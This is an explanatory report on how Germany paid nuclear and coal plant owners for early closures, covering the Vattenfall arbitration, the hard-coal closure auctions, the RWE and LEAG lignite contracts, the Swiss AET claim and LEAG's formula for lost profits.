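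UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, an entry in a United Nations database of investment cases, records that Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion. The company accused Germany of unfair treatment and indirect expropriation, among other things. Indirect expropriation leaves an investor with the title to an asset but destroys most of its value. The treaty thus gave Vattenfall another forum for an argument that failed in the Constitutional Court.

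Germany first argued that the tribunal had no right to hear the case because EU law bars investors from one member state from taking another to this kind of arbitration. The EU's Court of Justice had strengthened that position in 2018 with its *Achmea* ruling on a treaty between two member states. The tribunal rejected Germany's argument on 31 August 2018 (*Vattenfall AB, Vattenfall GmbH, Vattenfall Europe Nuclear Energy GmbH*, 2021). Germany then tried twice to have all three arbitrators removed, and failed in 2019 and again in 2020.

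The tribunal never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. On 4 March 2021 it ordered Vattenfall to hand over documents, and the next day the government announced the outline of the settlement. The two sides suspended the case on 11 March. The tribunal closed it on 9 November 2021, as ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) records. GroJIL's *Vattenfall Dispute Settled* (2021) notes that the settlement left some of the legal objections unanswered. In the contract, Germany maintained that EU law rules out such cases, and the companies denied this but promised not to bring any more.

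By the end of April 2021, defending the case had cost Germany €25.5 million, including €10.7 million for lawyers and €8.8 million for forensic accountants. Under the settlement, each side paid its own costs and half of the tribunal's. The government put its own cost of negotiating the settlement at €35,316, based on three five-hour meetings and the time to prepare for them.

The government had to pay the companies only once each had declared its own cases at an end. A company that breaks its promise not to start a new arbitration over the settlement loses its claim to compensation and has to repay what it has received, with interest.

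### Did the claim raise the price?

BMU told the committee that the arbitration had not influenced the amount of compensation. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* quotes Jochen Flasbarth, the ministry's state secretary, stressing that the price was far below the sum at stake in Washington. Vattenfall received only 30% of its claim, but claimants choose their own figure, so the low percentage is weak evidence for the ministry's account.

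A better argument for the ministry is that RWE, which had no arbitration case in Washington, received the same €33.22 as Vattenfall. The volumes also followed from the court's rulings and the ownership of the plants. If the government had paid extra to end the arbitration, Vattenfall would probably have received better terms than RWE, and it did not.

This argument has a gap, because the government could hardly have offered Vattenfall a higher price than RWE for the same loss after the court had criticised parliament for treating competitors unequally. Any pressure from Washington would therefore have raised the price for both. The court had also left the method open, and the one the government chose gave a figure more than twice Irrek's estimate.

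The government had good reason to pay something to settle. Vattenfall's claim exceeded its eventual compensation by about €3.3 billion. If officials saw even a one-in-ten chance that Vattenfall would win its full claim, avoiding that risk was worth about €330 million to the taxpayer. But Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argues that investors usually inflate their claims and that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won. If he is right, Germany paid about as much as a defeat would have cost it.

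The bill for unused electricity also more than doubled between the 2018 law and the settlement. The arbitration had progressed in that time, but Vattenfall's second victory in the Constitutional Court, in 2020, is enough to explain why the government became more generous. The ruling also made it hard to keep using the 2019 price of €27.83, which had been agreed under the sales rule that the judges rejected.

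Without the arbitration, the government might have insisted on €27.83, and the settlement would then have cost about €400 million less, a sixth of the total. That seems a reasonable upper estimate of the arbitration's effect on the price, unless the government could have defended a price near Irrek's in court. The arbitration probably did more to bring about a settlement, and to make ending all lawsuits a condition of it, than to set the price.

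The threat has since lost much of its force. Germany's highest civil court held that claims of this kind between EU members are inadmissible, and investors in Dutch coal plants then gave up a €1.4 billion case against the Netherlands, according to Mealey's *Investors' $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024). In March 2021 the German government could not count on this defence, because the tribunal hearing its case had already rejected it.

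### The tax that cost more than the closure

Germany lost more over a tax on nuclear fuel than it did in the settlement. It enacted the tax on 8 December 2010, the same date as the law that extended the reactors' lives. Operators had to pay whenever they loaded new fuel and started a chain reaction with it. The tax brought in €6.285 billion between 2011 and 2016.

One operator paid about €96 million in nuclear fuel tax for a reactor in 2011 and then sued. A finance court in Hamburg referred the case to the Constitutional Court, which declared the tax void on 13 April 2017. According to the court's summary (Federal Constitutional Court, 2017), the constitution lists the kinds of tax and assigns the revenue from each to the federal government, the states or both, and parliament may not invent new kinds. Parliament had called the fuel levy a consumption tax, but a consumption tax is meant to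 fall on private spending, and companies use reactor fuel to make a product. Two of the judges thought that parliament could create new kinds of tax, but they still considered this one void because the Bundesrat had not consented to it.

The judges also refused to limit their decision to the future, so the tax had never been valid and the state had to return the money. The refund was about 2.6 times the €2.43 billion the state later paid for the closures. The tax's legal flaw had nothing to do with nuclear safety or the owners' rights, and a levy of the right legal kind might have survived.

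The compensation came from taxpayers, however, whereas the refund returned money that the companies had paid to the state, which had used it for years. The refund was a cost in the sense that the government had already spent revenue it had no right to.

The fuel tax may also have distorted Irrek's estimate. He took his costs from Brokdorf's accounts for 2011 to 2016, when operators paid the tax. He left out 2017 because credits to the owners, partly related to the tax, skewed that year's figures. If the earlier accounts included the tax as an expense, he subtracted a cost that the companies later got back. If the fuel lasted a year and the plant generated about 10 TWh in that time, a tax payment of €96 million comes to nearly €10 per MWh. Adding that to his estimate of €15.59 would close more than half of the gap between his figure and the government's.

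### A fixed sum in 2021 or an exact one in 2023

Under the 2018 law, nobody would have known how much the state owed until the last reactors had closed. According to the Bundesumweltministerium's draft, the claim would have arisen at the end of 31 December 2022, and only for electricity volumes that no plant had used by then. In principle this is the more accurate method, since the state pays for actual losses rather than a forecast.

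The method was less accurate in practice because the result depended on how much E.ON chose to buy and at what price. The owners would also have waited more than eleven years for the first payment. The government expected that any new law passed without the companies' agreement would lead to further lawsuits and delay payment for several more years.

The 2021 settlement fixed both the volumes and the price before the last reactors closed. The companies were not entitled to more compensation if E.ON could not use all the power it had bought. They also could not sell power the state had paid for to another operator, so they would not be paid twice. The one adjustment was for EnBW, which might still need up to 2 TWh of Krümmel's volume for its Neckarwestheim 2 reactor. EnBW promised to pay the government €13.92 for each megawatt-hour of this volume that it produced, so the government could recover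 at most about €28 million, or just over 1% of the settlement.

RWE said the fixed sum brought legal certainty and would strengthen confidence in Germany as a place to invest (S&P Global, 2021). Friends of the Earth Germany welcomed the agreement but called the compensation much too high.

The settlement also left neither side able to correct the price later. German power prices rose steeply from the second half of 2021, after both sides had signed, and stayed high through 2022. Compensation calculated in 2023 from the prices of the final years could have been much larger. If prices had collapsed instead, the government would have overpaid and could not have recovered the difference.

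## Choosing how to close: contract, auction or unpaid order

For coal, the government chose how to close the plants before parliament set any dates. It negotiated contracts with the lignite companies and held auctions for the owners of hard-coal plants. Unpaid closure orders would cover the hard-coal plants that remained after the auctions.

### The options Germany weighed

The plan came from a commission the government appointed in 2018, officially the Commission on Growth, Structural Change and Employment but usually called the Coal Commission. The government asked it for a closure schedule, a final date, and accompanying legal, economic and social measures. According to the government's draft closure law, *Entwurf Kohleausstiegsgesetz Kabinettfassung* (2020), the commission proposed leaving about 15 GW each of hard coal and lignite in 2022, and at most 8 GW of hard coal and 9 GW of lignite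 in 2030. Parliament adopted these figures. The commission also proposed closing plants through agreements with the lignite operators and tenders for hard-coal and small lignite plants.

Germany later explained to the European Commission what else it had considered:

| Method | Outcome | Germany's reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU carbon price and renewables targets alone | Rejected | Emissions would fall across Europe but not reliably in Germany, and nobody could plan which plants would close when |
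| National minimum carbon price | Rejected | It would raise costs for German power and industry, and the right level is hard to find |
| Closure from 2020 without pay | Rejected | It would interfere more strongly with the owners' property rights |
| Negotiated contracts | Chosen for lignite | Plants and mines have to close together, and two companies held 90% of capacity |
| Auctions, then unpaid orders from 2027 | Chosen for hard coal | Owners can import their fuel, so each plant can close on its own |

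Germany worried that a minimum price would act slowly if set too low, and that if set too high it could shut many plants at once, causing sudden job losses and putting the power supply at risk. It thought coal taxes and stricter environmental standards had the same problem. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, replied that the government had never seriously considered a minimum price, which would have charged polluters instead of paying them.

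A carbon price floor would have cost taxpayers less, but it could not have guaranteed a closing date for any particular plant. The next few years supported the government's point about planning. The average price of an EU carbon permit rose from €25 a tonne in 2020 to €81 in 2022, which should have driven coal plants out of the market. But the average German power price rose from €30.50 to €235.40 per megawatt-hour over the same two years, so burning coal became more profitable.

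Germany objected to unpaid closure on legal grounds, but those grounds were less settled than the table suggests. The lignite owners and their critics disputed them for years.

### Why only the hard-coal owners had to bid

Lignite plants burn coal from the mine next door, so closing a plant early changes how much a company digs, where it digs and when it starts restoring the land. In the Rhineland, RWE owns all the mines that feed its plants. Mining on that scale has to be planned many years ahead, but an auction would have left the order of closures undecided until the bids came in.

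An auction also needs rival bidders. If two companies own nearly everything on sale, each can ask for a high price because the government must buy from one of them. RWE made this argument against a tender, though it had an interest in negotiating. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024) argue in *The economics of coal phaseouts* that negotiation has a weakness too, because the owner knows what its plant is worth and the government does not, whereas competing bidders reveal their true closing costs. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argued that well-designed tenders would have suited lignite better than lump sums.

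Germany put the result into a closure law and a linked contract with the lignite companies. The mining authority of Saxony told the Bundestag in its *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2020) that neither could work without the other. The law authorised the contract, and the contract set out how the companies would receive and use the money. The authority also thought that a law imposed without the Coal Commission's consensus would probably have contained less detail on closing dates and payments, because detailed orders to individual companies interfere with their rights and the state would have had to justify every detail.

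### How the auctions worked

In each auction round, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, announced how many megawatts (MW) it wanted to close. Owners bid the price per megawatt at which they would stop burning coal, up to a legal ceiling. Winners received the price they had bid and could convert their plants to another fuel.

When owners offered more capacity than the regulator wanted, it divided each bid by the plant's past yearly CO2 emissions per megawatt and accepted the lowest results first, so the lowest price did not always win. For example, a bid of €60,000 per megawatt for a plant that had emitted 5,000 tonnes a year per megawatt works out at €12 per tonne of yearly emissions. A bid of €50,000 for a plant that had emitted 2,500 tonnes works out at €20, so the regulator would accept the more expensive bid first.

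Some plants, especially in the south, were so important for keeping the grid stable that they would have to stay on standby even after winning the auction. From the second round, the regulator added a "network factor" to their bids when ranking them, which moved them down the list, so that the state would not pay for closures that could not fully take place. No plant with this factor won in that round (Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021)).

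| Round | Year | MW wanted | MW accepted | Accepted bids per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047 to €150,000, average €66,259 |
| 2 | 2021 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 | 2021 | 2,481 | 2,133 | €0 to €155,000, average €102,799 |
| 4 | 2021 | 433 | 532 | – |
| 5 | 2022 | – | about 1,000 | – |
| 6 | 2022 | – | 472 | The legal maximum |
| 7 | 2023 | 542 | about 280 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

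The fifth round's volume is the seven-round total minus the other six rounds. The legal ceiling was €165,000 in the first round and €155,000 in the next two, then fell further to reward owners who sold early.

Competition lowered prices. In the first round, owners offered to close more capacity than the regulator wanted, and the average winning bid was 40% of the ceiling. The state paid about €317 million to close nearly 4.8 GW, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). In the third round, owners offered too little capacity, so every bidder won, including those that had asked for the ceiling price. The average winning bid was 55% higher than in the first round, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021).

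By February 2023, after six rounds, the auctions had cost about €700 million, according to a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen that the Hertie School summarises in *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The first and third rounds account for more than three-quarters of the total.

### What the threat of unpaid closure did

Hard-coal plant owners who did not win payment at auction faced closure without compensation. From 2027 the regulator orders the remaining plants to close, oldest first. If an auction for the 2024 target or a later one attracted too few bids, the regulator could immediately order closures to cover the shortfall, according to SMARD, its data service.

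A hypothetical plant earns €30,000 per megawatt a year and could run for ten more years. Without a phase-out, its owner would want about €300,000 per megawatt to close today, ignoring discounting. If the owner expects an unpaid closure order in four years, staying open would earn only €120,000, so any higher payment is a gain. If a power shortage then doubles yearly earnings, staying open would earn €240,000, more than the highest price ceiling in Germany's auctions, and the owner will not bid.

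Germany's sixth coal-closure auction, in 2022, drew one successful bid, for 472 MW at the legal maximum price (TXF, *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender*, 2022). Germany held the auction while trying to keep coal plants running longer to get through the energy crisis (Wettengel, *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis*, 2022). *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, attributes the lack of bids to high power prices and to price ceilings that no longer covered what owners would give up by closing.

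In the last round, the regulator carried out its threat to order plants off coal without pay. Six small plants with about 280 MW won, which left a shortfall of 262 MW, so the regulator ordered the next plant on its age list, EnBW's Heilbronn 7, to stop burning coal 30 months after the order. That plant has nearly 780 MW, about three times the shortfall. At the highest price accepted in that round, a plant of its size would have received about €66 million. Over all seven rounds, 41 plants with around 10.7 GW won payments and the regulator ordered three others with 1.4 GW to stop, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023).

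The threat of an unpaid closure order may have lowered bids, but its effect is hard to separate from that of competition because nobody can observe what owners would have bid without it. The zero bids in the second and third rounds suggest that some owners saw little value in continuing to run their plants, and a coming unpaid order would have reduced that value further. But the sixth and seventh rounds, when the threat was closest, did not attract enough bids. The threat was more reliable in securing closures, because when too few owners bid, the regulator could order plants to close and meet its target without raising the price.

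Frontier Economics also criticised the order in which plants closed. The CO2 rule and the falling ceilings meant that efficient modern plants were among the first to go while older ones kept running. Modern plants tend to run for more hours, so they emit more per megawatt each year even though they emit less per unit of electricity. Hamburg's Moorburg plant, for example, opened in 2015 and closed in 2021 with compensation. When a plant like that closes, a dirtier one may replace part of its output. Frontier Economics would have preferred a system of tradeable allowances for burning coal, similar to the nuclear plants' transferable electricity volumes. The nuclear volumes had too few buyers, but this was less likely to be a problem with dozens of hard-coal plants.

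Agora Energiewende, a Berlin think tank, also warns other countries that closure auctions do not suit every market.

### The cost per megawatt

The closure law lists each lignite unit's capacity, so it is possible to compare the lignite contracts with the auctions.

| | Payment | Capacity | Payment per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coal auctions, rounds 1 to 6 | About €700 million | About 10.4 GW | About €67,000 |
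| LEAG | Up to €1.75 billion | 6.7 GW | Up to €263,000 |
| RWE | €2.6 billion | 8.8 GW | €295,000 |

On this measure, closing a megawatt of lignite cost about four times as much as closing a megawatt of hard coal. The gap is even wider if we count only the lignite units due to leave the market by the end of 2029, the cut-off date for compensation according to the Saxon mining authority. RWE's figure is then about €450,000 per megawatt and LEAG's about €630,000.

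The biggest omission in a per-megawatt comparison of lignite and hard-coal payments is the mines. Hard-coal owners were paid only for their power plants, while the lignite payments also cover restoring land and supporting miners. These costs account for €1.2 billion of LEAG's €1.75 billion. The remaining €550 million comes to about €83,000 per megawatt, close to the auction average. The same adjustment does not work for RWE, because Germany justified RWE's entire payment as compensation for lost profits.

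RWE is paid in instalments worth only €1.7 billion in present value, or about €193,000 per megawatt. But most auction winners had to stop within a year or two, while some LEAG units may run until 2038, and a closure that far away should cost less. The lignite figures also leave out separate payments for three units that will spend one to four years on standby before closing permanently.

The plants also differ. Lignite is cheap to dig once the mine is open, so lignite plants would have been the last to leave the market, and their owners gave up more profit. Lignite also emits more CO2 per unit of power, so the contracts would look better in a comparison per tonne avoided, though Germany told the European Commission that it could not give a reliable figure per tonne. The auctions attracted the owners willing to accept the least, so the average of €67,000 does not show what it would have cost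 to buy out the hard-coal plants whose owners held out.

Even so, RWE's price is difficult to justify by the plants alone. The mines, the long negotiation with a dominant owner and the wish to avoid a lawsuit probably all contributed, and the contract does not price any of them separately.

### Were the lignite owners owed anything?

RWE argued that the payment was compensation Germany owed it. It said its property included its plants and mines, the whole business built on them, mining rights that the state could not revoke, and operating licences without an end date. It claimed especially strong protection for its expectations because such large investments depend on planning decades ahead. It also argued that it had complied with the EU's carbon market, which already regulated its emissions in full, and that the closure law demanded an additional sacrifice from one company.

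LEAG added that the law's transition period was too short. It said an adequate period would have been long enough to recover its investments in plants and mines, restore the land and make a reasonable profit, and it wanted at least the income it would have earned in that time. Its owners, the Czech energy group EPH and the investor PPF Investments, said they would have won compensation under the Energy Charter Treaty in any case.

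The critics' main reply was about the plants' age. Thirteen of RWE's 16 units opened between 1962 and 1976. Eight local energy companies said the owners should have recovered the cost of those units long ago, and that no one has a right to be protected from new rules until every investment has paid off. They cited a 2018 paper by the Bundestag's research service, which concluded from the nuclear judgment that the state could in principle close older plants without compensation once their owners had recovered the cost.

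Two other local companies disputed the claim about mines, arguing that an owner's protected use should extend only two or three years because the authorities usually approve a mine's operating plans for only that long at a time. ClientEarth pointed to the Netherlands, which had banned coal power and compensated only the Hemweg plant, because it was the only plant without a transition period. The European Environmental Bureau calculated from the 46-year average life of coal plants worldwide that only three of RWE's units and seven of LEAG's would close early.

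The nuclear judgment helped RWE by protecting the use of a plant, but it does not protect hopes of future profit. The nuclear owners' strongest claim rested on a specific promise that parliament had broken, whereas the lignite owners had only open-ended permits. The nuclear deal had also treated 32 years of operation as long enough to recover an investment. RWE's 13 old units will have run for 48 to 60 years by their closing dates, so by this standard RWE has little left to claim.

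RWE's three newer units are Niederaußem K, which opened in 2003, and Neurath F and G, which opened in 2012. Under the original dates in the closure law, Niederaußem K would have run for about 35 years and the Neurath units for about 26, so the Neurath units would have fallen short of the 32-year standard. The argument from age therefore supports a small payment for modern plants and perhaps one for extra mining costs, but not a payment for every unit.

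LEAG's lawyers justified compensation on grounds that do not depend on the plants' age. The Lexxion article based on their legal opinion describes the payment as the price of avoiding an uncertain lawsuit, worth paying even if the state might have won. RWE put its total damage at €8.7 billion, and the contract settled the dispute before a court could rule on it. If a court would have awarded either that sum or nothing, €2.6 billion would have been a fair settlement at a 30% chance of losing. But a German court would have been very unlikely to award the full amount, since €5.5 billion of it was lost profit. With a more realistic award of, say, €3 billion, the settlement would have been fair only if Germany was almost certain to lose.

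### What the contracts bought

The lignite contract settles every claim connected with the closures, known or unknown, under German, EU and international law, including claims for the cost of restoring and replanning the mines. Deutscher Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2021) reproduces the contract in draft.

The companies also gave up lawsuits against the closure law and against the contract itself. They may not file a constitutional complaint or support someone else's, and they must keep the companies they control from suing. They can still go to court to enforce the contract, resist a cut in the compensation, or challenge planning decisions and the regulator's orders.

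A separate clause rules out international arbitration, including claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. Germany stated in the contract that EU law already forbids such cases between EU members, but it still asked the companies to promise not to bring them. The penalties show that it feared arbitration more than lawsuits in its own courts. A company that breaks the promise not to sue in German courts must repay the government's legal costs. If it starts an arbitration, its whole group loses the compensation, and the government can reclaim what it has already paid.

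A promise from LEAG alone not to bring claims would have been of limited use, because a foreign shareholder can bring a treaty claim in its own name, as Vattenfall's parent company did over the nuclear plants. The draft therefore names RWE's parent company, EPH, PPF and LEAG's other shareholders as parties. RWE also needs the government's consent to sell a lignite plant or mine, which makes it harder for a new owner to escape the terms.

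Two signatories, EnBW and Saale Energie, received no money. EnBW's unit at Lippendorf closes in 2035, and Saale Energie's Schkopau plant closes in 2034. They gave the same waivers in return for fixed dates and the other terms of the contract. MIBRAG, whose mining those closures cut short, did not sign and was not paid. The Saxon mining authority saw no fundamental difference between MIBRAG's losses and LEAG's.

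The government also obtained the right to bring closures planned for after 2030 forward by up to three years without further payment, if it decides at least five years before the new closing date. For example, it could move the closure of LEAG's last units from the end of 2038 to the end of 2035 by deciding before the end of 2030. In return, the state agreed that the companies can demand new terms if it introduces a carbon price aimed specifically at lignite. They have no such right if the general carbon price changes, including through the EU's carbon market.

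The value of the arbitration promise depends on how tribunals treat Germany, and their record is mixed. IISD's *First ICSID award against Germany* (2025) reports that one tribunal ordered Germany to pay €240 million to offshore wind investors, the first such award against it under the World Bank's arbitration rules. Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors’ 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026) reports that another unanimously rejected a €353 million claim by Irish and German wind investors. The promise was worth less for RWE, a German company with no treaty claim of its own against Germany, than for LEAG's foreign owners. Yet RWE got more per megawatt, so fear of arbitration probably did not determine the price.

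### The Swiss claim from outside the contracts

Hard-coal owners who did not sell at auction did not sign a waiver, and one of them has taken Germany to arbitration. Azienda Elettrica Ticinese (AET), a utility owned by the Swiss canton of Ticino, holds just under 16% of a coal plant at Lünen in North Rhine-Westphalia that opened in 2013. German municipal utilities own 79%, and Salzburg AG of Austria owns the rest. The owners decided not to bid in the auctions so they could run the plant until the regulator closes it without compensation, around 2031.

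AET now wants compensation for income up to 2053, the end of a 40-year operating life. Switzerland is not in the EU, so Germany cannot rely on its argument against arbitration between EU members. Germany left the Energy Charter Treaty in December 2023, but the treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025). Because AET belongs to a Swiss canton, it also could not count on the exception that let Vattenfall bring a case before the Constitutional Court.

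The campaign group Alliance Sud argues against AET's claim in *Dangerous precedent*. A 2011 vote in Ticino requires AET to leave the plant by 2035, so it is claiming income for 18 years in which it could not have owned a share. The plant has also lost more than €400 million since it opened, and its owners turned down the chance of a payment.

AET answers that a minority shareholder could not make the other owners bid. Alliance Sud replies that AET chose to be a minority shareholder. That seems right about the missed auctions, but AET has a better point about age. Lünen will have run for about 18 years, far less than the old lignite units that the state is paying RWE to close. An auction payment would also have been small compared with the €1.4 billion Lünen cost to build. A 750 MW plant that won at the first round's ceiling would have received about €124 million. However, Lünen has lost money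 every year, so it may have had little profit left to lose.

A win for AET would weaken the threat of unpaid closure behind the auctions. Owners from outside the EU could refuse to bid and then claim more from a tribunal than the regulator would have paid. Alliance Sud counts 15 German coal plants with majority foreign owners, nine of them hard-coal plants. Owners from other EU countries, however, would face the legal obstacle that AET avoids.

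AET registered its claim in October 2023 and filed its main arguments in July 2024 (Azienda Elettrica Ticinese's *Memorial*). Germany replied in March 2025 with its *Counter-Memorial*. Four German and Swiss campaign groups applied in February 2026 to make submissions on climate policy. In its latest filing, dated 18 May 2026, Germany argues that AET never had German law properly checked before investing, and that between 2011 and 2017 AET either made too little effort to sell its share or considered it worthless (Transnational Dispute Management's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v Federal Republic of Germany* (2026)). The case was still pending at the end of June 2026, according to the Investor-State Law Guide's *Azienda Elettrica Ticinese v. Federal Republic of Germany*.

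## Paying when the future is unknown: LEAG's formula and the moved dates

Germany could offer RWE a fixed sum because the calculation behind it counted profits only up to the end of 2026. LEAG's units close later, in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, so calculating its lost profits would have meant guessing the price of power and carbon permits around 2040. Germany and LEAG therefore rewrote their contract so that LEAG gets part of the money for certain and the regulator calculates the rest year by year as the prices become known.

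### Why a lump sum would not do

The 2020 closure law promised LEAG €1.75 billion whatever happened to the power market. If carbon permits became so expensive that its last units would have closed by 2032 anyway, LEAG would still have received compensation for profits up to 2038 and beyond.

An 800-megawatt lignite unit that runs for 4,500 hours a year produces 3.6 million megawatt-hours (MWh). If the power price is €10 per MWh higher or lower than forecast, the unit's profit changes by about €36 million a year, or €144 million over four years. Between 2020 and 2022 the average German price moved by more than €200 per MWh. The European Commission requires that a payment be limited to the minimum necessary, and no forecast made in 2021 for the years after 2038 could prove that. Bayern Innovativ's *EU releases funds for coal phase-out* also attributes the longer review of LEAG's payment to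 the late closures and the profit forecasts they required.

In June 2024 the Commission found, after a preliminary review, that it could accept up to €1.75 billion under certain conditions. Clean Energy Wire's *EU "in principle" approves €1.75 bln phase-out compensation* reported this as approval, but Germany still had to change both the law and the contract, which took 17 more months.

The governing parties attached the change to a bill that abolished a levy on gas customers, and the Bundestag passed both on 6 November 2025. The committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025), records only one comment on the LEAG payment, from the Christian Democrats, who welcomed the progress. Their rapporteur, Lars Rohwer, disclosed that he sits on the supervisory board of LEAG's mining company. The Commission gave its approval on 18 November,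 which removed the last obstacle, according to Energie-Chronik's *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force* (2025). The parties to the contract signed the amended version in December.

### What LEAG receives in any case

The first part of the guaranteed money is a refund of about €376.8 million, which the state owed LEAG at the end of 2025. LEAG had paid that amount into two companies that save for restoring its mines while it waited for Brussels to approve the aid. The second part is five yearly instalments of €91.5 million, from 2025 to 2029, which the state pays directly into those companies.

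According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*, which carries the Commission's announcement, the first stage of the payment covers three kinds of extra cost:

- payments to employees who lose income when they retire early or move to other work
- additional costs of restoring the mines
- lost interest on the money that LEAG is saving for that restoration

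When a mine closes early, the savings for its restoration have less time to earn interest. For example, €100 million invested at 3% a year grows to €134 million in ten years. If the restoration work starts ten years sooner, LEAG has to find the missing €34 million elsewhere.

The guaranteed part of LEAG's compensation may be smaller than news reports suggest. The refund and the five instalments in the law add up to about €834 million, so up to €916 million depends on future profits. A report by the German press agency dpa, carried by European Newsroom, gave €1.2 billion for fixed costs, which would leave up to €550 million for lost profits. The €1.2 billion may be Germany's estimate of LEAG's extra costs, of which the law guarantees only a part.

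With €550 million for lost profits, LEAG's price per megawatt was close to the average in the hard-coal auctions. Raising that amount to €916 million brings the price to about €137,000 per megawatt, roughly twice the auction average.

### The formula for lost electricity profits

The later part rests on two formulas, which appear in Annexes A and B of the amended contract, published as the Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025), and again in the closure law. Annex A covers electricity. For each closed unit and each year, it estimates what the unit would have earned if it had still been running:

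ET = [P × OE + (PMV + PG + PSD + PW) × Infl − (1 − FMV) × (BK/η + RHB) × Infl2025 − (1 − FMV × FMVB) × (C/η × EUA) − (KWFIX + TBFIX) × Infl2025] × (PN − SVK × Q) × BH × FA

The expression in square brackets is the profit on one MWh. The factors after it give the number of MWh.

| Term | Meaning | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of power for delivery in the year in question, averaged over trading in the year before | Energy exchange |
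| OE | Price in the hours when the unit ran, divided by the average price of all hours | Unit's last three years |
| PMV, PG, PSD, PW | Income per MWh from burning waste, selling gypsum, helping to balance the grid and selling heat | Unit's last three years |
| BK | Cost of lignite and its transport, €1.97 per MWh of heat in the fuel | Fixed in the contract |
| η | Share of the fuel's heat that becomes electricity | Unit's efficiency |
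| RHB | Other supplies used to make one MWh | Unit's last three years |
| FMV, FMVB | Share of lignite replaced by free waste, and the biological share of that waste | Unit's last three years |
| C | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh of heat in the fuel | Unit's last three years |
| EUA | Price of carbon permits for the year in question, averaged over trading in the year before | Energy exchange |
| KWFIX | Fixed costs that LEAG saves by closing the plant, €19.52 per MWh, or €13.24 for five units | Fixed in the contract |
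| TBFIX | Fixed costs that LEAG saves in the mine, €11.28 per MWh and later €16.91, or €9.31 and later €14.03 for the same five units | Fixed in the contract |
| PN − SVK × Q | Capacity of the unit, less the power it gave up by supplying heat | Regulator's plant list and unit's last three years |
| BH | Hours in the previous year when the unit would have covered its variable costs | Hourly exchange prices and unit's costs |
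| FA | Share of such hours that the unit really used, at most 1 | Unit's last three years |
| Infl, Infl2025 | Price increases for energy and for industrial supplies | Federal statistics office |

The five units with lower fixed costs are Lippendorf R, Schwarze Pumpe A and B, and Boxberg Q and R. The higher mine costs apply in the last three years for which LEAG can claim, presumably because a mining company needs time to shed staff and equipment after losing its customer.

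The two terms for waste reduce different costs. If free waste replaces 10% of the lignite, fuel and supply costs fall by 10%. If half of that waste is biological, carbon costs fall by only 5%, because LEAG needs no permits for the biological half.

### One year with a profit and one without

Suppose one of the five units has 800 megawatts of capacity, turns 40% of its heat into electricity and closes at the end of 2035. It burned no waste and supplied no heat. It earned €5 per MWh in other income and spent €2 per MWh on other supplies. Prices have risen by 20% since 2025. Burning lignite releases 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh of heat, so each MWh of electricity needs permits for one tonne. The unit would have had 5,000 profitable hours, but in practice it ran in only 90% of such hours, which leaves 4,500.

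The table works out the payment for 2036 with a carbon price of €75 and two different power prices. All the prices are invented.

| Per MWh of electricity | Power at €110 | Power at €90 |
|---|---|---|
| Power sales (price × 1.1) | €121.00 | €99.00 |
| Other income (€5 × 1.2) | €6.00 | €6.00 |
| Fuel and supplies ((€1.97 ÷ 0.4 + €2) × 1.2) | −€8.31 | −€8.31 |
| Carbon permits (1 tonne × €75) | −€75.00 | −€75.00 |
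| Fixed costs of plant and mine ((€13.24 + €9.31) × 1.2) | −€27.06 | −€27.06 |
| **Result per MWh** | **€16.63** | **−€5.37** |
| Result for 3.6 million MWh | €59.9 million | −€19.3 million |
| Payment for this unit | €59.9 million | Nothing |

With power at €90, the unit would in reality have run for fewer hours, but the result would still have been negative. The unit breaks even at a power price of about €95. Carbon permits cost more than all other inputs combined, and the cost of lignite hardly affects the result. The claim therefore depends mostly on the gap between the power price and the carbon price.

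Higher mine costs apply from the third year, so at the same prices, the unit that makes a profit of €59.9 million in 2036 would make only €39.5 million in 2038.

LEAG can claim for up to five years after each closing date, and never for a year after 2042:

| Unit closes at the end of | Years that count | Number of years |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 to 2033 | 5 |
| 2029 | 2030 to 2034 | 5 |
| 2035 | 2036 to 2040 | 5 |
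| 2038 | 2039 to 2042 | 4 |

If the formula gives zero or less for a unit two years in a row, LEAG permanently loses its claim for that unit, even if prices recover in the third year. The annex does not specify whether a loss at one unit reduces the payment for another in the same year.

### How close the formula comes to the real loss

The formula uses actual prices to determine how long the plants would have stayed profitable, which nobody could have known when the companies first signed the contract. If prices in 2036 show that a unit would have become unprofitable because of high carbon prices, the state will pay nothing. Most of the remaining inputs are fixed in the contract or taken from the unit's last three years of operation, so the parties have little left to dispute.

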